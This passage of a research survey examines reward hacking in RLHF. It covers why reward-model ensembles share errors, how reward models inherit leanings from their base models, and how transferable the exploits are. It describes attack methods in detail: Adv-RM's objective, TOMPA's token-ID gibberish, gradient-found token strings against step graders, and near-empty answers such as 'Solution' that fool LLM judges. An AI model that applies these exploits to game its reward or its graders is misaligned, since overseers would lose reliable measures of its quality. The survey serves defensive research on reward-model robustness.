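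To explain why five separately pretrained models would all make the same mistake, Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work on ensembles. That work showed that disagreement between members is informative near the boundary between good and bad examples but too small far from the training data. The policy can move into a region where annotators haven't compared any responses, and all members extrapolate there in the same way.

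A toy example shows why rules for combining reward models' scores do not help. Suppose annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, in data where lengths varied by about ten words around the average. Five reward models learn to add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points per extra word. Quality actually stops rising at ten extra words, but the data has no comparisons involving summaries longer than that.

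| Extra words | Lowest score | Mean score | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 0.85 | 5.15 |

The members disagree six times as much about the longer summary, but their mean score is also six times as high. Every rule in the table therefore favours the longer summary, and would favour a still longer one. Subtracting the variance works better in principle, because variance grows with the square of the distance, but with a weight of 0.5 the penalised score would not start to fall until 500 extra words.

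An ensemble would work in this example if its members had learned slopes with different signs. That happens when the data contain no information about a feature, so the sign of its slope depends on the seed. The ensemble fails when the data determine the direction of a preference but not where the preference ends.

Length and copying fit this account, since preferred summaries in the TL;DR data were slightly longer and copied slightly more. Lists fit less well, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Something else must have biased most of the members the same way. It could be a feature correlated with lists, such as thoroughness, or a bias from C4 that all five pretraining runs shared. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because the runs used the same architecture and text collection.

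### Why synthetic labels gave a better result

Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in the same year, using finetune ensembles of five reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters each. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model replaced human judges. This model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. It labelled the training pairs and was also the standard for evaluating the results.

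In best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final yardstick score by up to about 30% over single reward models with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with 25% of the labels flipped. In reinforcement learning, neither taking the ensemble's minimum score nor penalising variance among its scores stopped overoptimisation on its own, but either method did when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

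Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast, including the kind of error in the labels. Randomly flipped labels have no consistent direction, so their effect on a reward model depends on its seed. Coste and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed far more from the start when the labels were noisy. Averaging the members' scores and penalising disagreement work best on this sort of error. Human annotators also err at random, but they have systematic tastes as well, which every member learns.

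The 7-billion-parameter model both wrote the labels and judged the results, so if it overrates long answers, a policy that learns to write long answers will score higher even if its answers are no better.

Finally, the two studies optimised their policies by different amounts. Coste and colleagues mostly stopped reinforcement learning after 3,000 steps, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty, for 20,000 steps on TL;DR and Helpfulness. The step counts are not directly comparable, but a policy that stops early may not yet have found the exploits that all ensemble members share.

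Neither team varied these factors separately, so how much each one contributes is unknown. Their results are still compatible. In both studies, finetune ensembles beat single reward models, but overoptimisation still occurred under reinforcement learning when the KL penalty was absent or weak. The studies differ on whether a small penalty eliminates the remaining overoptimisation. The one that used human preferences is closer to how developers train reward models.

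### Disagreement as a warning sign

The idea that a shared pretrained model limits an ensemble is older than either study. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested whether disagreement within an ensemble of finetuned models reveals where its members are wrong. If it did, developers could penalise responses the models disagree on during training or send them to human annotators.

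They first trained a reward model on all the TL;DR comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. Then they trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. For each pair of summaries, they measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the truth and how much its members disagreed. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members, where disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error.

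Gleave and Irving let an ensemble of reward models choose which 4,096 comparisons to label, but the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and they proposed training several pretrained models instead. Eisenstein and colleagues later tried a version of this, and their results support the suspicion. However, five pretraining runs were still not enough to expose the exploits that the members shared.

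Most later work has tried to make ensembles use less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces separate reward models with one model that has three output layers on a shared body. In a synthetic test with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the standard for judging outputs, this performed about as well as three separately fine-tuned reward models. This suggests that separate fine-tuning adds little diversity.

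Two other approaches also reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs. Zhai and colleagues (2023) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small set of additional ones for each member. Ramé and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several reward models into a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both papers studied only finetune ensembles. These methods may provide the same protection with fewer resources, but their members still share a pretrained model and its errors.

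*RewardUQ* (2026) extends the comparison to more recent base models, the Qwen3 family from 600 million to 32 billion parameters. It covers four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles of small output networks and of LoRA adapters. A method scores better for being confident when it ranks two responses correctly and worse for being confident when it ranks them wrongly. An ensemble makes a confident mistake when its members roughly agree on the wrong ranking, which is close to what the previous section called a shared error.

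No method was consistently best. The starting model made the largest difference. Methods that keep the base model frozen did much better when they started from a model already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs than from an ordinary Qwen3 model. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes to larger models being overconfident.

*RewardUQ* does not test whether the T5 result about pretraining seeds holds for current models, because all members of each ensemble start from the same model and the study involved no reinforcement learning. Repeating the T5 experiment would mean pretraining several modern models that differ only in their seed, which few groups can afford. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their T5 checkpoints, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters.

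### Changing the preference data

If shared errors came mainly from the particular comparisons used in training, giving each ensemble member different comparisons would help. In the simplest test, described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data. They used one for reinforcement learning and the other to measure the results. Scores rose on both models, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point.

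The gap is the part of the gain that did not transfer, so it is a lower bound on how much the policy exploited the first reward model. The true amount may be much larger, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, and both halves of the dataset came from the same annotation project. Exploiting an error from either shared source would raise both scores. Eisenstein and colleagues point out the pretraining problem and conclude that the experiment may understate reward hacking.

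Gleave and Irving tried a milder version, training each ensemble member on a random half of the comparisons and counting each one twice. Any two members therefore had about half of their comparisons in common. Disagreement between members tracked error slightly better than when all members trained on all the data, but the difference was within the margin of error. Random subsets of one dataset reflect the same annotators' habits, so there is little reason to expect them to produce very different reward models.

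Annotators' habits can produce an exploit regardless of the base model. Gleave and Irving describe how Ziegler and colleagues (2019) collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries and trained a policy on them. The policy learned to copy the first sentences of each article. Ziegler and colleagues blamed time pressure on annotators, who preferred copied text because they could quickly tell it was accurate. Any reward model that learns well from such labels will reward copying, whatever its seed or base model, and one that predicts the labels more accurately will reward it more reliably. An ensemble can correct this only if it includes a member trained on comparisons from people who worked differently.

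Changing the dataset altogether is a stronger test than splitting it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) kept the base model fixed and trained reward models on two datasets that do not overlap. They used Skywork, which has about 77,000 comparisons, and samples of between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, which has about 850,000. They measured which values the reward models favoured, using a method described below. The source of the data made little difference, but reward models trained from different base models became more alike as the amount of data grew.

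That result covers only two datasets and one narrow set of preferences. It suggests that swapping one general-purpose preference dataset for another may add less diversity than their different names imply. It provides no evidence about datasets designed to differ, such as one labeled by expert annotators who had time to check facts.

### Changing the base model

A reward model built on Llama, Meta's family of open models, and one built on Google's Gemma differ in pretraining text, architecture and instruction training, as well as random seed. Christian and colleagues asked how much of this difference remains after preference training.

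They asked a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored many possible words as the reply. They then compared the ranks of words from two groups that psychologists have validated. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

The team began with ten public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included, on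 average, five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

In an earlier analysis of public reward models, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked words. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. For the "greatest thing" question, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave its highest to versions of "Freedom".

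Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models themselves, before any reward training. They compared them with a trick from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_base(y | x) · exp(β·r(x, y))

where π_base is the original model's probability, r is the reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Solving for r gives

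r(x, y) = (1/β)·log( π_new(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ) + a constant for the prompt

Any two language models can serve as π_base and π_new, so any pair defines the reward that would turn one into the other. The team weighted this reward by each word's average probability under the two models, so that words neither model would write did not dominate. For the reward that would turn the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model into the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the highest-scoring word was "Freedom" and the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. The gap generally grew with model size, so larger base models, at least in these two families, are not converging on the same preferences.

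The controlled part of the study used those two small models as bases. The team trained reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. In the runs with different amounts of data, the difference between the two bases largely went away only after about 100,000 comparisons.

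A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, behaved differently. Reward models built on it favoured communion words even more than Gemma-based ones did, and the gap remained after training on about 106,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues also found a wide gap between public Llama-based and Gemma-based models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The developers of those models had added a term to the training loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

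An ensemble benefits from inherited leanings if they differ between its members. A response that scores well only because it matches Llama's leanings should gain less from a Gemma-based member, whereas five fine-tunings of Llama would all overrate it. The same reasoning applies to T5's pretraining seeds, but switching base models changes the pretraining much more. Inherited leanings are also a reason to build the reward model and the policy on different bases. The KL penalty already keeps the policy close to its original behavior, and a reward model with the same leanings would push it in the same direction.

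More preference data, however, makes each reward model more accurate but also makes reward models built on different base models more alike. This similarity is harmless if the data are good, because the models converge on what people want. But if annotators consistently favoured something undesirable, such as copied text, the models converge on that too, and an ensemble of them has less of the diversity it would need to detect the error.

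The study by Christian and colleagues supports these inferences only indirectly. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, so a preference for one of them is not an exploit. Most of the measurements concern single words, whereas the exploits that reinforcement learning finds are features of whole responses, such as length or format. Christian and colleagues note that earlier searches for high-scoring multi-word replies found similar patterns, which is encouraging but preliminary. The controlled runs also used fixed random seeds, so they do not show how much the gap between two base models would vary between fine-tuning runs.

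## Exploits found by optimisation against one reward model and scored by others

The controlled experiments mostly compared reward models on responses from ordinary policies. A harder test is to train a policy to find responses that one reward model overrates, then score those responses with other models. Few teams have published such a test, and the design of the best-known one makes transfer look rarer than it is.

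### An attacker that plays two reward models against each other

Bukharin and colleagues named their method Adv-RM. It needs two reward models: A, the one under attack, and B, which provides a second opinion. The team converts both models' scores to z-scores. The attacker starts as an ordinary language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

A(x, y) − λ·B(x, y), if A(x, y) > T(x)

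A(x, y) − 25, otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the average score that A gives to the starting model's responses to prompt x, so a successful attack must score above this average on A. The team considered rewarding any disagreement between A and B, but dropped the idea because both models can rate a response highly and differ only in how highly. Subtracting B's score steers the attacker towards responses that B rates as bad, and the team made this pressure strong by choosing λ from 8, 10 and 12.

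The formula heavily penalises exploits that fool both models. With λ = 10 and a threshold of 0, a response that scores 0.1 on A and −2 on B earns 20.1, while one that scores 2 on both earns −18. A response that scores 3 on both earns −27, which is lower than the −26 for a response that scores −1 on A and so doesn't fool it.

The team first tried the method in a synthetic setting. They fine-tuned two reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, changing only the order of the examples. The larger reward model that had labelled the data served as the reference. Under the strict test (above average on A, far below average on the reference), Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of training prompts and all held-out prompts. Ordinary reinforcement learning against A, run for three times the best number of steps, succeeded on less than 3% of the prompts in each set.

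Two fine-tunings of one T5 model shared about 89% of the gain from best-of-n selection. The Llama result shows that models this closely related can still have unshared errors large enough for a directed search to find a bad response to almost every prompt. The search has to be directed, since success on the training prompts fell from 93% to 16% when A and B had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

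Even a finetune ensemble would catch most of these exploits, because the attacker looks for responses that B scores very low. If A scores a response 0.5 and B scores it −3, the ensemble's mean is −1.25.

### Three public reward models with three different flaws

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark of reward model accuracy. The table shows how often each evaluator rated the attack as the worse response in its pair. Standard errors are at most 6 points for the human raters and about 4 points for the two language models, which judged 128 pairs.

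| Attacked model | Second model (B) | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Flaw in the examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Llama-Nemotron 70B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | An in-house NVIDIA model | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron 340B | Llama-Nemotron 70B | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

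Finding a different flaw in each of the three models may not mean that exploits are specific to one model. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever first earns a high reward, and the Adv-RM paper suggests that its attacks may not be very diverse. A reward model could have dozens of flaws, many of them shared with other models, and a single run would still reveal only one or two.

Ordinary reinforcement learning against the same three models also produced exploits, though fewer. Human raters judged 18% to 24% of its responses to be worse than the alternative. For an ensemble used in normal training, the transfer rate of these exploits matters more than that of Adv-RM's attacks, because ordinary training doesn't search for responses on which two models disagree.

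### Why the transfer test understates transfer

The team scored Adv-RM's attacks with the other reward models and reported "some weak transfer" involving Skywork 27B and none between the two Nemotron models. The team's summary doesn't specify whether attacks transferred from Skywork, to it, or both.

The three models form six source-target pairs, and the training objective largely determined the results for two of them in advance. The attackers of Skywork 27B and Nemotron 340B both used Llama-Nemotron 70B as the second model and learned to write responses that it scores very low, so transfer to it was close to impossible. The finding of no transfer between the Nemotron models therefore rests only on the test from Llama-Nemotron 70B to Nemotron 340B. In that case, the attacker learned to lower the score of another NVIDIA reward model, which may share data or design with Nemotron 340B.

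The objective also affects transfer to models not used in the search. Suppose reward models A, B and C score a pool of equally weak responses. Their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and any two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The expected score from C is then one third of the sum of A's and B's scores, or half of A's score if only A's is known.

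| Scores from A and B | Expected score from C | Chance that C scores it above average |
|---|---|---|
| A gives 2, B unknown | 1.0 | 88% |
| A gives 2, B gives −2 | 0.0 | 50% |
| A gives 0.5, B gives −3 | −0.83 | 15% |

All three rows describe the same models. Exploits usually fool C when the search optimises only against A, but rarely when it also pushes B's score down. Adv-RM's large weight on B moves it towards the bottom row, so we would expect weak or absent transfer even if the models shared a good deal of error.

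The transfer test therefore supports only a narrow conclusion: each of these reward models has some exploits that a second model would catch.

Some measures of reward hacking miss shared exploits too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains a policy against one judge and regularly grades its responses with a stronger judge from another model family. The paper defines hacking by the gap between the two judges' scores, so a response that fools both doesn't count as hacking. It acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

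### When disagreement is informative

In the synthetic setting, the team also measured the correlation between the two reward models' disagreement and the yardstick's score. It was −0.05 on ordinary responses, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality, but −0.70 on Adv-RM's responses, where those with more disagreement tended to score lower.

The first figure is consistent with Gleave and Irving's finding that disagreement within an ensemble only weakly predicts its errors. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that subtracting disagreement from the reward throughout training may mostly add noise.

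The second figure, −0.70, partly reflects how the team collected the responses. The attacker keeps A's score above the threshold and pushes B's down, so high disagreement nearly always means a very low score from B. Both models learned from the yardstick's labels, so the yardstick will usually score those responses low too. Exploits that fool both A and B would combine low disagreement with low quality and weaken the correlation, but the attacker was trained to avoid them. The correlation therefore shows only that disagreement can flag private errors once they become large.

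### Why Llama 405B missed most attacks on a Llama-based model

The rest of the table can be used to test the earlier suggestion that Llama 405B confirmed so few attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B because the two models share errors. The paper's only explanation for the low count is a general remark that attacks may fool language model judges as well, so what follows is an inference from its published numbers.

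Chance does not explain the low count, because the 47-point difference between Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1 is about eight times its standard error. The stricter procedure for language model judges does not explain the difference either, because it applied to both models.

Llama 405B confirmed fewer attacks than the other judges when the two responses in a pair were similar. For TextFooler, an older attack that produces such pairs by swapping words for synonyms, Llama 405B confirmed 1% to 2% of attacks, compared with 13% to 20% for the human raters and 27% to 56% for DeepSeek-R1. However, it confirmed most of Adv-RM's attacks on the other two models, so it can recognise bad responses when the difference is large.

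Shared errors among Llama models would explain all three rows. The attackers of Skywork 27B and Nemotron 340B learned to write responses that a Llama-based reward model scores low, so another Llama model should also rate them as bad, and Llama 405B did. The attacker of Llama-Nemotron 70B learned to write responses that a Llama-based reward model scores high, and Llama 405B did not rate most of them as bad. A preference for Llama-written text would not explain the difference, because the attacker was a Llama model in all three cases.

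The type of flaw is a competing explanation. Gibberish buried in a long text is easier to overlook than missing punctuation throughout, and DeepSeek-R1 may read long texts more carefully. The results for ordinary reinforcement learning against Llama-Nemotron 70B give this some support. Human raters judged 24% of those responses worse, but DeepSeek-R1 confirmed only 7% and Llama 405B 3%. DeepSeek-R1 is not a Llama model, so language model judges in general may miss some of Llama-Nemotron 70B's flaws.

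Two judges and three attacked models are too few to tell these explanations apart. A better test would have several Llama and non-Llama judges of similar ability compare the same pairs.

If shared Llama errors are the cause, the transfer is substantial. If human raters would have agreed with every attack that Llama 405B confirmed, Llama 405B missed about 71% of the real exploits of Llama-Nemotron 70B, while DeepSeek-R1 missed about 14%. Llama 405B may have given conflicting verdicts on some of the pairs it missed, so 71% is an upper estimate of how many exploits fooled it. Even so, the paper that found no transfer between two Nemotron reward models may also contain strong transfer from a Llama-based reward model to a Llama judge.

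### Gibberish that beats GPT-5

Adv-RM's attacks are mostly readable. *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack called TOMPA that does not require readable text. Language models read and write tokens, which are numbered fragments of words, and each model family numbers its vocabulary differently. Normally, software converts the policy's tokens into text and then converts the text into the reward model's tokens. TOMPA skips both conversions and passes the policy's token numbers directly to the reward model. A number that stands for an English word in the policy's vocabulary may stand for a piece of code in the reward model's, so the reward model receives nonsense from the start. Reinforcement learning then searches for nonsense that scores well.

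The team used a Llama policy to attack a reward model built on Qwen3, which ranked sixth on RewardBench 2, and a Qwen3 policy to attack one built on Llama 3.1, which ranked first. They trained the policies on 10,000 real user prompts and tested them on 100 others, with eight responses per prompt. For comparison, they also scored GPT-5's answers and sequences of 2,048 random tokens.

| Reward model | GPT-5's answers | Random tokens | TOMPA | TOMPA responses that beat GPT-5 |
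|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-based, 8B | 8.12 | −7.94 | 16.86 | 98.0% |
| Llama-based, 8B | 17.48 | −3.42 | 33.64 | 98.0% |

Random tokens outscored GPT-5 on 1% of attempts under the Qwen3-based reward model and never under the Llama-based one, so the reward models don't overrate unfamiliar input in general. The policies had to find particular sequences, which took about 1,500 training steps.

The method finds exploits in both reward models. The policy trained against the Qwen3-based model settled on repeated fragments of Chinese, Arabic and programming code, while the one trained against the Llama-based model settled on broken bits of text mixed with placeholder tokens that Llama's vocabulary reserves for special uses. The team did not score either policy's output with the other reward model, so there is no direct evidence that the exploits transfer.

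Two details suggest that transfer would be low. Some of the reserved tokens may have no equivalent in Qwen3's vocabulary, so it may be impossible to present the exploit faithfully to the Qwen3-based model. The exploits also work only near a particular length, which makes them look closely fitted to one model. When the responses were cut to fewer than 1,024 tokens, both reward models gave them low or negative scores. The Llama-based model's score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens and over 30 at 2,048.

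The attack has limited relevance to ordinary training, where conversion to text would usually alter such sequences before they reached the reward model. Both reward models come from Skywork's V2 series, so the result covers two base models but only one developer.

### Opposite failures in models that grade reasoning steps

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar search on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. It used the models' gradients to find short token strings that raise the scores of incorrect solutions to competition mathematics problems.

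With 100 added tokens, the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The added strings also raised its score on problems from the following year's competition, from 0.31 to 0.92. The score from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model rose only from 0.29 to 0.35 at best, and the score from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

The paper reports transfer from one set of problems to another, with the reward model unchanged. The comparison between models still shows that a search that succeeds easily on one model can fail on a larger model from the same developer. The Qwen result is harder to interpret. The team had to insert the tokens before the solution, and they used the lowest step score as the Qwen model's overall score, whereas for Skywork they used the score of the last step. One bad step is enough to lower a minimum, so this rule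 may explain Qwen's resistance.

When the team attached a solution to the wrong question, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model typically lowered its score by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's score hardly changed. Policies trained against the Skywork model drifted towards elaborate but flawed reasoning, while those trained against the Qwen model drifted towards very short answers that avoided errors by saying almost nothing. An ensemble that takes the lower of the two scores would catch the mismatched solutions. It might also catch both kinds of drift, but only if each model gives low scores to the text that the other overrates.

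### Searches that do not penalise a second model

Without a penalty on a second model, a search can find whatever raises the score, including exploits that several models share. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a search against a single judge, Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere. They trained another language model to write a short set of instructions for each question, and gave the answering model both the question and the instructions. They did not train the answering model. The reward was the judge's grade for the answer, from 1 to 10.

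On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 160 open-ended questions, the instructions raised the average grade by 0.64 for the smallest answering model, 0.35 for a larger one and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B. They also raised grades from judges not used in training. This is the opposite of Adv-RM's result, and one likely reason is that the training here had no penalty on a second model.

However, the higher grades may be partly deserved, because good instructions can improve an answer and any competent judge should grade a better answer higher. People rarely detected the attack when the team asked whether they could, but this doesn't establish whether the answers were better. The gains on other judges are therefore an upper bound on how much the exploits transfer.

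*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) comes closest to a full comparison of sources and targets, although it doesn't study exploits. It uses one reward model to guide a language model's choice of words and another, trained on a different preference dataset, to score the result. The paper measures how much two reward models differ by how often they disagree about pairs of responses to the same prompt, averaged over 300 prompts. The gain was smaller when the guide was a Qwen-based Skywork model and the scorer was UltraRM-13B, whose preferences differed more from the guide's. This fits the T5 results, where the share of the gain that carried over followed the correlation between models. The study has no measure of true quality, so it can't show how much of the gain on the scorer was error.

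### What repairing one reward model reveals about others

Training a reward model to resist its known exploits gives indirect evidence about whether other models share them. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of Adv-RM's attacks to the training data as examples of bad responses, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked. Because Adv-RM finds only responses on which two models disagree, its failure gives no evidence about exploits that fool both. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that resistance to one kind of attack often does not extend to others.

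*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a similar repair that failed. The researchers recorded the behaviours that a policy had exploited and trained a new reward model to correct them. The old and new models were about equally accurate on test data. A policy trained against the new model still rose and then fell in measured quality while its reward kept climbing. Most of the exploits in this second run differed from those in the first.

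This is weak evidence that two closely related reward models have different exploits. The researchers had trained the new model specifically to reject the old exploits, so it should share fewer of them than an independently trained model would. A policy also stops searching once it has a high-scoring exploit, so an old exploit that didn't reappear may still work. The result shows more clearly that a reward model has many exploits and that a single optimisation run finds only some of them. Comparing the lists from two runs therefore underestimates how many exploits the two models share. To measure transfer, researchers have to score the exploits from one run with the other model.

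*RewardExplainer* (2026) offers weak evidence that several reward models share some interpretable flaws. It examined 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B and identified six features that seemed to raise scores without improving quality, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. It then fine-tuned three reward models, including RM-Mistral-7B, on data built to target these features. All three improved on two benchmarks of susceptibility to such tricks. The improvement in the other two models suggests that they had similar biases, though extra training on well-constructed pairs might have helped them anyway. Testing each model directly for the same flaws would show whether they share them.

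## The same flaws tested across many reward models and judges

Searching for exploits in one reward model reveals only the flaws that the search happens to reach. Several teams have instead tested a fixed list of manipulations on many models. If a manipulation fools most of them, it would probably fool an ensemble of those models too.

### Claims of quality inside the answer

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote pairs of responses from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They tested ten leading public models: seven reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and three generative reward models with 8 to 70 billion. For each rewrite, they measured the loss, which is how much less often a model preferred the better response. The table shows losses for seven of the rewrites in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

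| Rewrite | Median loss | Range across the ten models | Models below 50% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments call the correct code bad and the wrong code good | 60 | 35 to 86 | 8 |
| Each program has the other one appended, where it never runs | 48.5 | 17 to 78 | 7 |
| The prompt opens with a copy of the better response and an instruction to ignore it | 13.5 | 3 to 43 | 1 |
| The two responses swap answer formats (mathematics) | 10.5 | −1 to 23 | 0 |
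| A jailbreak script surrounds a harmful request | 7.5 | −8 to 82 | 2 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 5 | −6 to 17 | 0 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 |

The misleading comments exposed the most widely shared weakness. A comment has no effect on what a program does, yet every model lost at least 35 points of accuracy, and eight of the ten preferred the wrong program more often than the right one. Labelling both programs bad instead left eight models within 7 points of their original accuracy. So the models were treating a claim about quality as evidence of quality, rather than reacting to the presence of comments.

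Wu and colleagues did not test where this habit comes from. Pretraining is a plausible source, because in ordinary text a comment that calls code bad is usually right. The ten models come from six developers, which makes a quirk of one preference dataset a less likely explanation, though developers often reuse one another's data. Eight of the ten are built on Llama, so the survey is a weak test of whether other base models share the habit.

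### Answers that contain no answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found their exploit by accident while training a policy with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and the judge kept accepting them.

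The team then tried ten near-empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on twelve judges and five sets of questions. The table shows how often ten of the judges accepted them, and its last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one set. Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are generative reward models trained to check answers.

| Judge | Grade-school maths | Competition maths (AIME) | All five sets | Worst case |
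|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% | 82.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 54.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 8.5% | 3.7% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 3.9% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.4% | 14.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
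| o1 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Some of these responses came from a policy that had exploited Qwen2.5-72B, so this is also a transfer experiment with that judge as the source model. The published rates are for single judges, but some are high enough to prove that the same responses fooled more than one judge. On grade-school maths, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 87.6% of near-empty responses and Llama 3 70B accepted 83.4%. At least 71.0% of the responses (87.6 + 83.4 − 100) must therefore have fooled both, which means that at least 81% of those that fooled Qwen also fooled Llama 3 70B. At least half of the responses fooled both of these judges and Llama 3 8B.

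Other combinations offer much better protection. OpenAI's o1 accepted more near-empty answers than Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on grade-school maths, and far fewer on competition maths. Requiring both judges to accept a response lets through no more near-empty responses than the stricter judge would alone. That limits the rate to 6.3% or less on each of the five sets, compared with up to 17.6% for o1 alone and 28.2% for Claude alone. So combining two judges can help even when both have the same kind of weakness. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

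Much of the weakness comes from the scoring prompt. Removing the question and leaving only the response and the reference answer cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths and from 54.0% to zero on competition maths, perhaps because the judge had been solving the problem itself and comparing its own solution with the reference. But on NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the prompt doesn't fully explain the weakness.

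Training also affects how easily a judge is fooled. Multi-sub RM was trained from Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had graded. It accepted 1.1% of near-empty responses, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. The larger model's weakness apparently did not carry over through its grades, perhaps because most of the graded answers were real attempts. Multi-sub RM also used its own prompt, which may explain some of the difference. When Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of opening sentences labelled as wrong answers to the training data, a 7B judge accepted 0.1%. None of the ten test responses were in those examples.

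Asking the judge to reason first and then taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably lower the overall rate. Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The five attempts form an ensemble, but they all come from one judge, so voting can't remove an error that the judge makes consistently.

### Different words, same meaning

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models and judges with ten manipulations, five that add noise to the prompt and five that restyle the responses. They measured each model's confidence, meaning the Bradley-Terry probability it gives the better response, rather than counting reversed rankings. The effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls. If the falls are normally distributed, an effect size of 0.4 means that about 66% of pairs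 lose confidence.

The table gives their results on chat prompts from a benchmark called RM-Bench.

| Manipulation | Models with a significant loss, out of 26 | Range of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the responses | 22 | −0.08 to 0.74 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 20 | −0.22 to 0.45 |
| Add an irrelevant web link to the prompt | 13 | −0.17 to 0.53 |
| Add an irrelevant username to the prompt | 12 | −0.16 to 0.51 |
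| Add typos to the prompt | 11 | −0.30 to 0.39 |
| Translate, lengthen and add Markdown structure | 11 | −0.21 to 0.70 |
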